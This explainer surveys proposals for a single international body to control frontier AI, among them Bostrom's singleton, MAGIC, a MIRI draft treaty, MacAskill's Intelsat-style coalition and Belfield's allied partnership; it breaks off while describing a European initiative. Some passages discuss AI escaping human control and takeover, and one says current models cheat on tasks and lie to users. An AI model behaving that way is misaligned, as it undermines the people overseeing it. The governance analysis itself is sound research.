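# A Single AI Authority Created by International Agreement

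## What is an AI authority created by agreement?

An AI authority is the only body allowed to build the most advanced AI systems or license others to build them. No such body exists. One could emerge if a single developer pulled so far ahead that nobody could challenge it, or if governments agreed that one organisation should do this work and everyone else should stop. Exclusive control based on such an agreement is called an agreed monopoly.

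The systems to be controlled are frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and the interest in controlling them comes largely from what may follow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do essentially all the intellectual work humans can, and superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Definitions vary. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) reserves "AGI" for systems that do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise, a higher bar than many people set. The outcome is unipolar if one actor holds decisive power once such systems arrive, and multipolar if several do.

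### The argument from a fast takeoff

The usual story of a unipolar outcome is a race that somebody wins, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It depends on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives his three cases: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom models the process with a simple ratio:

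rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from human researchers. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself, so each gain in ability increases the effort that goes into the next one. Suppose the system's effort equals its intelligence, *I*, and recalcitrance stays at a constant *k*. Then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, which gives exponential growth with a doubling time of about 0.69*k*. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth is faster still.

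Bostrom then compares the length of a takeoff with the leads that countries have held in earlier technology races. For six strategic technologies of the Cold War, from the fission bomb to missiles with several warheads, the second country trailed the first by between about one month and about sixty. A takeoff of a few days would fit within any of those gaps, while one lasting several decades would leave many projects advancing at the same time. A moderate takeoff could produce one winner or several, and Bostrom gives an example in which it produces one. Each project takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence, reaching the crossover after nine months, and the leading project starts six months ahead. When the leader finishes, its nearest rival is still three months short of the crossover. The leader now has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and power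 large enough to dominate everyone else, and can use it to shut its rivals down.

Many people still reason this way, which Amadori, Behrens and colleagues call the dominance doctrine in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*. In Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and concludes that democracies must stay ahead of China. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander compares the winner's position to that of the United States when it alone had nuclear weapons. He says the winner has a strong incentive to act before the other side catches up, if only to bring about a bloodless regime change.

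The weakest step is probably the one before the crossover. *Superintelligence 6* gives reasons to doubt that a project reaching human level would soon supply most of the inputs to its own improvement. For example, if Google made web search 10 per cent faster, and its employees spent half a per cent of their working hours searching, the company would save only 0.05 per cent of its work time, a real but tiny feedback loop. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reports a broader objection he had often heard, that progress will be continuous and spread over many projects, rivals will trade for or steal each other's technology, and coalitions will form against the leader. He thinks one project could still come out on top, but he argues from historical analogies and considers his case at best one argument among many.

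Both sides of this dispute ask whether a developer could win control, but neither considers that states might grant it. If takeoff were as slow as anyone has proposed, and five national programmes stayed level for twenty years, the five governments could still sign a treaty in any of those years that gave all further work to one organisation. A fast takeoff doesn't rule out an agreement either, provided that states reach it beforehand. Speed may well change how likely states are to agree, but an agreement can produce a single centre of control at any speed.

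### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom's term for the general condition, which he used well before *Superintelligence*, is "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

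The concept is much wider than world government. A democratic world republic would count, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Even a moral code could qualify, if everyone followed it and it gave those who complied enough of an advantage to draw in the rest. All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race, that independent powers may be unable to solve.

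A singleton can form through conquest or a decisive technological lead. Bostrom also describes a gradual path, in which support grows as people come to see that some problems need a singleton to solve them. A catastrophe might speed this up, just as world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. A singleton that states set up before anyone has a powerful technology could share the gains from it more equally than one formed by whoever got the technology first.

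The main danger of a singleton is that a bad one would ruin everything at once. When an ordinary state stagnates or turns tyrannical, other states may overtake it, intervene in it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers. None of these correctives would operate inside a bad singleton. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. That trend is fairly weak evidence, since the number of sovereign states has also risen considerably since 1945.

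An AI authority would be narrower than a singleton, at least at first. Its member states would keep their armies, taxes and borders and give up one activity. Within that activity, the authority would need something like the first of Bostrom's two powers, since it could not allow a rival builder. It might not stay narrow. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if AI progress feeds on itself strongly enough.

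### What *Superintelligence* says about collaboration

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a joint international project could work even if states could not monitor each other. He thinks a project backed by enough countries would have a good chance of building superintelligence first, especially if any competitor had to stay small to avoid detection.

Bostrom is less hopeful about getting states to join. The International Space Station, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider show that large scientific collaborations can succeed, but their partners mostly wanted to share costs. When security is at stake, a country that expects to succeed alone has a reason to stay out, and a country that does join may use what it learns in a secret programme at home. Bostrom recalls the 1986 Reykjavík summit, where Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with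 the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, saying that the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. Bostrom concludes that countries may need to build close trust before they can collaborate on a pivotal technology.

In a later chapter, which *Superintelligence 28* summarises for the same reading group, Bostrom argues that collaboration would remove the pressure to skimp on safety in order to win. It should also slow progress, limit the damage from conflict over the race, and spread both safety ideas and the eventual gains more widely. He would like it to start early, while no country knows whether it stands to gain more than the others. But early on, few people think the matter important enough to bother with. For now, he therefore suggests only a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be developed for the benefit of all humanity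 and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Such a principle is easy to endorse because it restrains nobody.

Bostrom also thought that an international project might warrant extreme security, up to near-total isolation from the outside world. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, pointed out that such secrecy makes much less sense if building AI is slow and incremental. The objection applies to any agreed monopoly in a slow takeoff, which would have to operate for years in full view of outsiders. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) explores a looser arrangement, in which one or more companies build AGI under a government framework while investors in many countries hold shares. Bostrom describes this as close to the status quo and does not claim great confidence in it. It would spread ownership without necessarily creating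 a monopoly.

### Three routes to an agreed monopoly

The most familiar route is a new AI development project that several governments fund and oversee together. It could hire its own researchers or contract the work to existing companies. The project would become a monopoly only if it outpaced other developers or governments shut them down.

Governments could instead merge their existing national projects, pooling staff, data centres and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A merger deals with the strongest rivals by making them part of the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists as an open question how an American national project could bring in other projects, including foreign ones. One difficulty is proving that a partner has handed everything over, because a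 government that kept a copy of its weights and enough computing power could still run its old model.

A treaty can also start by banning frontier AI development everywhere except inside one licensed body. That body might be a new organization or an existing, internationally supervised laboratory. The monopoly covers only the signatories, and its strength depends on how well they can detect cheating.

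In practice the routes overlap. As Forethought observes, proposals for an international project generally require all frontier development to happen inside it, so they include a ban. The order still matters because one half of the plan may fail. A joint project without a ban would be one more competitor in the race, though perhaps a very well-funded one, whereas a ban without a joint project would halt frontier development.

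### Monopoly in law and monopoly in practice

Forethought would accept either a "de facto or de jure monopoly" on AGI development. The United States had a de facto monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, when no other country had them, though no treaty reserved them to it. That monopoly ended when the Soviet Union built its own bomb. A de jure monopoly exists when an agreement forbids everyone else to build, though some of the parties can still build in violation of it. An agreement among a few friendly states would create a mixture of the two. Its members would be bound by law, while outsiders would be held back, if at all, by the size of the project's lead and by limits on their access to chips.

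The monopoly doesn't need to last long to be worth having. Forethought wants it mainly to gain time, and thinks that being able to pause for even a few months while AI is improving very fast could be hugely valuable.

### Building and forbidding

An AI authority could police AI development without running a laboratory of its own. Barnett and Scher favour first building what they call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work on demand. They would follow it with a Halt, a worldwide moratorium that lasts until the field can justify confidence that continuing is safe, which they think could take decades. A body that ran such a regime would need inspectors and some way to enforce the rules.

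They compare this with a national project in which the United States races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. They rate the risks of losing control of AI and of war as low under a Halt and high under the national project. They rate the risk of misuse by malicious actors as low under both, and the risk of lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in as medium under the Halt and high under the project. The ratings come from two researchers who expect near-term superintelligence to escape human control by default, and a reader who doubts that premise will see less reason to forbid building it. The two options also differ in who acts as well as in whether advanced AI is built, since the Halt is an international effort and the national project is one country's bid for dominance. A joint international project to build advanced AI would still carry the technical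 danger of building it, but might provoke much less fear of war.

Forethought prefers an authority that builds AI, with much larger training runs than would otherwise happen, so that it can slow down at crucial points. A halt postpones the benefits of AI along with the dangers, and Barnett and Scher concede that it is not a complete strategy. One note in the Forethought series takes a middle position, which would restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. Its author is unsure whether developers can separate the two.

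### What frontier training needs

Whichever form it takes, an authority has to control what goes into frontier AI. The most tangible input is chips. Barnett and Scher note that frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, and a handful of firms dominate the supply: Nvidia designs many of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that the factories depend on. An agreement that included the few governments with jurisdiction over these firms could therefore control who buys the chips. Data centres can also be controlled, because they are large, hard to move and use a great deal of electricity. Forethought suggests spreading a joint project's data centres across its founding members and giving each member a way to switch them off. Methods are much harder to contain, because they spread through published papers and the people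 who know them. A better method can also reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability. Governments can recruit the staff who know these methods, or forbid citizens to work for outside projects, but they cannot make knowledge that has already spread secret again. The finished model's weights are a file that can be copied, and a thief would need enough chips to run the model but would not have to train it.

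## What would a worldwide AI authority look like?

The simplest design puts the chips, the staff and the model weights inside one guarded institution and forbids frontier development everywhere else. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed such an institution in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*.

### One laboratory for the world

MAGIC's member states would enforce a moratorium on training any other model with more than a set amount of computing power (compute). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, gives this threshold as 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of training. Specialised systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would stay legal. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that people can misuse models below the threshold, but argue that these models act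 under supervision and that humans can largely control them. That argument is less convincing now than it was in 2023, because companies now sell software agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) describes the laboratory as a closed site with an isolated network, strict access rules and staff who hold security clearances. Researchers from around the world would work there on how to control very powerful AI. They would develop new capabilities only after world leaders and AI experts had judged that doing so was safe and beneficial. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as a precedent for such secrecy. The precedent is mixed, because Soviet agents inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed bomb designs to Moscow.

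Staffing the laboratory would be awkward because it needs experts who can pass security checks and have no conflicts of interest, while member states will expect to see their own nationals there. Some members might get no access to the internal research at all. Hausenloy and colleagues think these countries would still join for the economic benefits and greater safety, and they promise signatories an equitable share of what the consortium produces. They cite TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, as a model for sharing, and credit it with letting developing countries produce life-saving medicines invented elsewhere. But TRIPS also obliged those countries to grant drug patents, and they won clear recognition of their right to override those patents only after years of dispute. A promise to share the benefits of AI fairly would need much firmer terms.

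Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether governments would agree and what laws a ban would require. They suggest only a possible start, in which the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development impose national moratoriums that lead to a treaty. They take encouragement from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. But chemical companies had substitutes to sell. The substitute here would have to be specialised AI, such as better fraud detection, which is unlikely to satisfy a government that hopes general systems will give it military superiority.

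### A ban first, a project later

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), is the most detailed draft. It contains fifteen articles of treaty text with commentary, and in effect puts into legal form the Halt that Barnett and Scher had argued for earlier that year.

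Article I of the draft commits every party not to develop superintelligence or allow work that materially advances towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for medium-sized ones. It also restricts research into better training methods, because these would let smaller runs reach dangerous levels of capability. People could keep using existing models, and a technical body could exempt safe applications, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even from the upper limit. Because this body would decide who may train large models, it would be an AI authority that licenses developers but does not build AI itself.

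An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, would control the agreement. The Council acts by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. When delay would endanger security, the head of the technical body can change the limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Amending the treaty itself also requires only the Council's consensus. Other parties can recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because the two countries dominate AI and because they expect an agreement that few governments can alter to adapt faster. The terms are hard on other countries, since one could sign, give up frontier AI, and later find that the United States and China had rewritten its obligations. If it withdrew in protest, it would have to give up or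 disable its clusters of AI chips.

The aim is worldwide membership, because a narrower halt would soon fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause alone for around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would probably hold for a couple of years before someone else caught up. Members would keep their chips for permitted uses, while non-members would face export controls and perhaps sanctions. As a last resort, any party could take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres, against a state or group that was trying to build superintelligence. The other parties would agree not to retaliate. The Council would review each action afterwards, but because it acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

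Taiwan, where TSMC makes its chips, needs separate treatment because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

They don't expect governments to adopt all this at once, so they describe one hypothetical path in six stages. American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, healthcare networks and other critical infrastructure. Both countries would start tracking chips. Next would come secure lines between officials, confidential yearly reports on the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of major training runs. In the third stage, the two governments would negotiate limits and test ways to check them, and in the fourth, the full agreement would take effect. The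 fifth stage is for solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend, along with problems such as mass unemployment and concentrated power. The world would build superintelligence only in the sixth stage. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the ban include a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution.

This gradual path fits badly with the urgency of Scher and colleagues' case. Training continues without a cap through the first three stages, and they warn that delay spreads chips and gives governments time to build secret facilities. Delay may also bring models that can automate much of AI research. Once a dangerous model exists, an authority has to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which requires more intrusive powers. In late 2025 they judged that the agreement would be technically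 sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, and each year spent on declarations and hotlines makes that judgement less likely to hold.

### The UN and CERN as models

A global project could also come under the United Nations. Forethought thinks a UN project would be more legitimate than one run by a smaller coalition and more likely to include China, but less feasible. It also expects a UN project to need more concessions to authoritarian governments and sees a risk of stalemate in the Security Council. That risk is serious because each of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto binding enforcement. A UN authority would therefore find it hardest to act against the countries most able to break the rules. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by letting states act on their own judgement, but this makes it easier to pass off an ordinary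 attack as a Protective Action.

An AI project supervised by the UN would not necessarily have a monopoly, since the UN could run a laboratory while national and private ones carried on as before. The same is true of a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN cannot stop a country from building its own accelerator, and ITER, a fusion experiment involving 35 nations, cannot stop anyone from building a rival reactor. An AI project that closely followed either model would only pool money, researchers and perhaps safety findings.

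Some advocates want more than this. Scher and colleagues class both Miles Brundage's proposed "CERN for AI" and MAGIC as joint global projects for avoiding a race, which implies some ban on rivals. Forethought would rather copy Intelsat, the organisation behind the first global satellite communications network, than the usual models of CERN and the Manhattan Project. CERN is scientific and the Manhattan Project was military, whereas the main uses of AGI are likely to be commercial.

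Other designs would let a joint laboratory build advanced models within limits. Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty drafted by Tolga Bilge under which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and even the laboratory could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Duncan Cass-Beggs and his co-authors would set the limits by risk instead of compute. Their joint laboratory would take over development above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could pass an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed. Scholefield and colleagues recommend no joint laboratory, and many developers could still build models under their proposal. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee audits of large projects and pause any whose risks were unacceptable.

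### Should the authority build at all?

MAGIC and the draft by Scher and colleagues both set their main limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. MAGIC allows one institution to build AI above that limit, while the draft prohibits this, with exemptions.

The usual argument for an exempt project, made by Bostrom, is that collaboration removes the pressure to skimp on safety. Miotti and Wasil likewise expect the cap on everyone else to let MAGIC do its research without getting locked into a race. This is a good argument against leaving development to rival companies, but not against a complete ban, which would end the race just as well. Besides pointing to the benefits that a ban postpones, supporters of building can argue that researchers will learn to control powerful systems faster if they can experiment on them, and perhaps use them to help with the work.

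Scher and colleagues argue that even a careful institution would not be safe enough, because nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align superintelligence. Automated training, rather than a developer writing code line by line, sets a model's hundreds of billions of weights or more, and nobody can tell with certainty from these weights why the model made a particular choice. Current models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts, and users can fairly easily talk them into producing output that developers try to block. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only at levels of ability where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, a single project losing control would be enough for disaster, even if it had no rivals.

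The failures of current models show that developers lack reliable methods. They are weaker evidence that an institution with ample time and no competitors would lack them too. Such an institution might find better methods, and it could at least stop when it saw a warning. But it might not see one, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

The project could use that time to build the most capable models it can still control and have them work on alignment. Scher and colleagues object that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones bring more of the danger the research is meant to remove. The models would also have to be either trustworthy or useful despite being untrustworthy, and Scher and colleagues doubt that they would be either. They concede that the plan might work if developers were far more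 cautious than today's, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

People who favour building worry that a halt might have to last for decades, during which governments will change, countries will quarrel and chips may spread. If it collapsed after fifteen years with little progress on alignment, the race would resume on better hardware. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement might fail. They still want one that could last for decades, because a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. World leaders could end a long halt early.

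The two designs might look much alike at first. MAGIC could not develop new capabilities until leaders and experts called it safe, and if they never did, it would remain a safety institute inside a ban. Scher and colleagues also envisage an eventual monitored project. The designs would differ while the experts disagreed, because MAGIC would already have chips, staff and member states waiting for their promised benefits, all of which would create pressure to approve development. If governments want a joint laboratory at all, that pressure is a reason to give it a ceiling, as Bilge does. They would have to keep lowering the ceiling as training methods improve.

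### Monopolising only the dangerous capabilities

A limit on the size of training runs restricts helpful models as well as dangerous ones. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues for a narrower monopoly, covering only training runs that exceed a compute threshold and are meant to develop one of a few dangerous abilities. The main ones are automating machine-learning research and chip design. Others include producing potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes.

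AI research is singled out because of the feedback loop in Bostrom's takeoff model. Forethought attributes most of the danger to how fast AI would progress once it can fully automate this research. Systems that are easy to control would quickly be replaced by systems that may not be, and governments would have little time to respond to new technologies.

Governments could require permission for every training run above the threshold and grant it to trusted companies that accept oversight and agree not to meaningfully improve AI's research abilities. Or they could skip permits and ban only the training of large models that improve those abilities, which would be less restrictive but riskier. Only a handful of companies can afford such runs, so the international project could audit each model at intervals during training or place supervisors inside the companies. Forethought thinks companies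 would have little reason to cheat when they could make large profits legally and penalties might include prison. It compares the offence to financial fraud, which is illegal even though no law can specify every form of it.

Governments would also pay for AI that helps people cope with rapid change, through grants, prizes or advance commitments to buy. Forethought suggests systems for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, education and finding agreements that benefit all sides. It hopes AI will become superhuman in these fields, as it already is at chess, before more general or more dangerous systems arrive. Industry would find this approach more acceptable than a blanket ban. Countries outside the project would get many of the benefits of AI progress, so they would have less reason to start their own programmes. Even a rival's access could be welcome, for example if both sides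 had AI that was good at finding treaties they could agree on.

Forethought acknowledges, however, that outsiders might turn a permitted model into a forbidden one by fine-tuning it (training it a little further). A reader of the note also doubted that anyone could draw a clear line around AI that does AI research. The task is harder than the comparison with chess implies, because a chess program needs to know only chess, while good policy advice takes broad knowledge and strong general reasoning, and machine-learning research is largely reasoning and programming.

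Scher and colleagues also exempt specialised applications, but above their compute limit they forbid everything that the technical body has not expressly allowed. They would prefer to regulate by capability, but they use compute because nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training it. Their rule seems safer, because a law about what a training run aims at gives little protection when the company cannot say what it will get. Courts can deal with fraud afterwards, but that may be too late if the model speeds up AI research. Forethought would accept slightly more risk from dangerous capabilities in return for the helpful ones, which is reasonable only if the world could survive the first serious mistake.

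| Design | Members | Who builds | Ban on outsiders | Who shares the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | States that sign | The consortium alone | All advanced AI development | Signatories, equitably |
| Ban-first agreement (Scher and colleagues) | All states, under a US–China council | Nobody above the limit, exemptions aside; perhaps a monitored project later | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Parties, through existing AI and chips for permitted uses |
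| UN-led project | In principle, all UN members | A UN laboratory or its contractors | None, unless states add one | In principle, all UN members |
| CERN-style laboratory | Participating states | The laboratory, alongside national and private developers | None, unless states add one | Participants, through shared research |
| Limited monopoly (Forethought) | Any group of states that sets up a project | The project for dangerous capabilities, companies for the rest | Large runs aimed at automating AI research or at catastrophic technologies | Members and outsiders, through the permitted AI |

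## Could a coalition of allies be enough?

Every worldwide design needs the United States and China to accept a common authority, and they may never trust each other enough to do so. The United States and its allies could start without China. They would pool their money, chips and researchers, stop other frontier development on their own territory, and reach agreements later with the countries they had left out. The coalition would bind only its own members, so its monopoly would depend on outsiders being unable to keep up, and China is the outsider most likely to keep up.

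### Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete plan for such a coalition is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher Will MacAskill proposed in a January 2026 Forethought note on what an international project should look like. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, members of Intelsat, the original satellite organisation, invested capital, earned returns on it and had votes in proportion to their use of the system. MacAskill would tie votes to investment instead. He includes a plain-English draft treaty but warns that the specifics are almost certainly off.

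MacAskill proposes nine founders. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share secret intelligence as the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essential parts of the semiconductor industry, which gives them real power over AI development. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to take part, though Taiwan could apply later. He would also encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would not agree to that. He concedes the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control over AGI.

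Members would need the project's approval to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. Companies could get approval if they avoided automating AI research, as under the narrower monopoly on dangerous capabilities. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for a lead that would let the project slow down.

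The plan also covers countries that never join. An outsider is "in good standing" if it has verifiably not attempted an unauthorised training run above the threshold and has not attacked members, for example through cyberattacks. Such countries could buy access to some of the project's models and trade in AI products. Members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty and to give them a fair share of resources that AI makes newly valuable. Countries in good standing would also receive profits from the tenth of the project's equity that the founders set aside for them. Half of this money would be split equally among them and half in proportion to population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and 190 countries qualified, each would get about $260 million a year from the equal half, and a country with 1 per cent of the world's people would get another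 $500 million. The project would shut outsiders that are not in good standing out of AI-related trade.

However, only members could buy frontier chips, which MacAskill defines as Nvidia's H100 (announced in 2022) or better. A country that followed every rule but didn't join would have to run its hospitals, banks and universities on older hardware or on services rented from members. This gives countries a strong reason to join, but it is harsh on those that have done what the project asked.

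### Who could outvote whom?

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These include choosing the developer, setting limits on the values that developers train into the AI, deploying models and judging whether an outsider is in good standing.

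The other shareholders could not pass anything the United States opposed, because together they have only 48 per cent. How much the United States needs their support depends on which shareholders hold voting equity.

| Equity that votes | US share of votes | Further equity the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 14.7 percentage points |
| Founders, and countries that have bought the whole 23% | 58% | 8 points |
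| Founders and countries in good standing | 68% | None |
| Founders only | 78% | None |

If all equity carries voting rights, the nine founders together have 67 per cent of the vote, a third of a percentage point more than the two thirds they need. If the eight smaller founders hold equal shares and one of them refuses, the United States would need votes from outside the group. If only founders vote, the United States has two thirds on its own.

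Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the lower half of the table seems more likely to apply. Companies and individuals who buy shares would get no vote, so the 23 per cent counts only to the extent that countries buy it. He does not specify whether the reserved 10 per cent carries votes. It probably doesn't, because he lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and would give seats on the board of governors only to countries that had supplied more than 1 per cent of the investment. If so, only the founders would vote when the project opened, and the United States would hold about 78 per cent of the votes. It would keep a two-thirds majority by itself until other countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 points on sale, which might never happen if companies bought most of them first.

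The rule that six founders must agree would then be the only check on the United States, though a substantial one, because four founders could block any major decision. MacAskill includes the rule in the main text of his note and in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. But the draft treaty omits it and requires only two thirds of the vote share. Under that text, the United States could at the start choose the developer, decide which countries were in good standing and amend the treaty alone. The omission is probably a slip, since MacAskill wants meaningful limits on American power. In a real treaty, including the rule would matter a great deal, as would a clause to stop the United States from voting it away.

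China would have less influence than the small founders. If it joined and bought the entire 23 per cent, and the reserved equity did not vote, it would have about a quarter of the votes, short of the third needed to block a major decision. It also would not count towards the six founders.

### Why would the United States share control?

MacAskill thinks the United States might agree to a joint project mainly because it would share very little control. The project would entrench American dominance by creating a monopoly that the United States largely controls, and allies would help pay for it. On current trends, he writes, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Allies could also supply researchers, who might be uneasy about helping to build AGI for one dominant country. Some of the best American researchers might feel the same about a purely national project,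 and might accept strict security more willingly in an international one. Finally, the project could secure the supply of chips. Its members might guarantee enough purchases to persuade TSMC and ASML to expand, and perhaps arrange for the most advanced chips to go only to them.

The offer of money is less persuasive than the offer of chips, because American companies have so far funded their largest training runs themselves. But they cannot so easily replace Dutch lithography machines or the Japanese and Korean firms in the supply chain.

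Allies could also make threats. They might refuse to sell the United States chips or chipmaking equipment, sell them to China instead, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, or close their markets to American AI. They might start an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker. At the extreme, some countries could threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. MacAskill admits that most of this is far outside present politics. He thinks it would become more plausible if leaders expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very quickly, with algorithmic efficiency rising, for example, 100,000-fold within a year. A country that expected one would see a risk of losing all power to whoever achieved it first.

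But he thinks it more likely that American leaders will see AI as important in the way electricity or the internet was. They would then care mostly about sharing costs, and the cost-sharing argument for a coalition is fairly weak, so they would be less likely to adopt his plan.

The other founders have a simpler choice. If the United States built AGI alone, they would have little control over it and no assured share in the gains. A minority stake with a founder's vote is much better than that.

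### An American project with allied partners

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge describes how to reach a similar coalition in smaller steps. Governments would first regulate large training runs at home, and an international agency would develop common safeguards. Governments would then sign a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that had not shown it was complying with the safeguards.

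The agreement needs few signatories because so few countries supply the chips. It would affect only a small part of the market, since Belfield and his co-authors estimated that these chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced. He also argues that countries cannot get round the controls for long by stockpiling, because each generation of chips soon goes out of date.

The United States and its allies would also form a public-private partnership with leading Western companies. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a pilot cluster and train one frontier model on it. If the pilot went well, they would build larger clusters and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects. Suppliers could help by selling the best chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively for a period. The coalition would gradually gain a near-monopoly within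 its own territory, and could abandon the plan if the pilot failed.

Belfield includes Taiwan but leaves out China because he considers a joint US–Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. He gives the allies less power than MacAskill does. The American government would make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, and the clusters would be in the United States under American security. Partners could object or leave. He compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter programme, which allies joined at one of three tiers according to what they paid. He acknowledges that this programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

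Belfield also compares the partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. He ranks the partnership first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding races, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse, second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, and several of them assume that the allies have real influence. For instance, he argues that a rival would fear a surprise attack less, because it would be hard to secretly persuade several allies to agree to one. But if the American government ran the site and made the decisions, it would not need their agreement. The allies would also have less leverage from threatening to leave once the model existed, since they could withhold future chips but could not take back the ones already in American data centres. MacAskill's proposals to give each founder an off switch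 and to divide the encrypted model weights among the founders would address this problem more directly.

Belfield does think the allies could bargain for a proper role by threatening to build a rival project. That project could combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology with British and Canadian researchers and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Even if it never caught up, the loss of those resources would slow the Americans relative to China. But as Belfield points out, the threat is weaker because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence, and neither Britain nor France seems likely to take over that role.

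### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, the French presidency announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a joint project without the United States. It is far smaller than the one Belfield had in mind. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists the founders as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, working with the European Commission.

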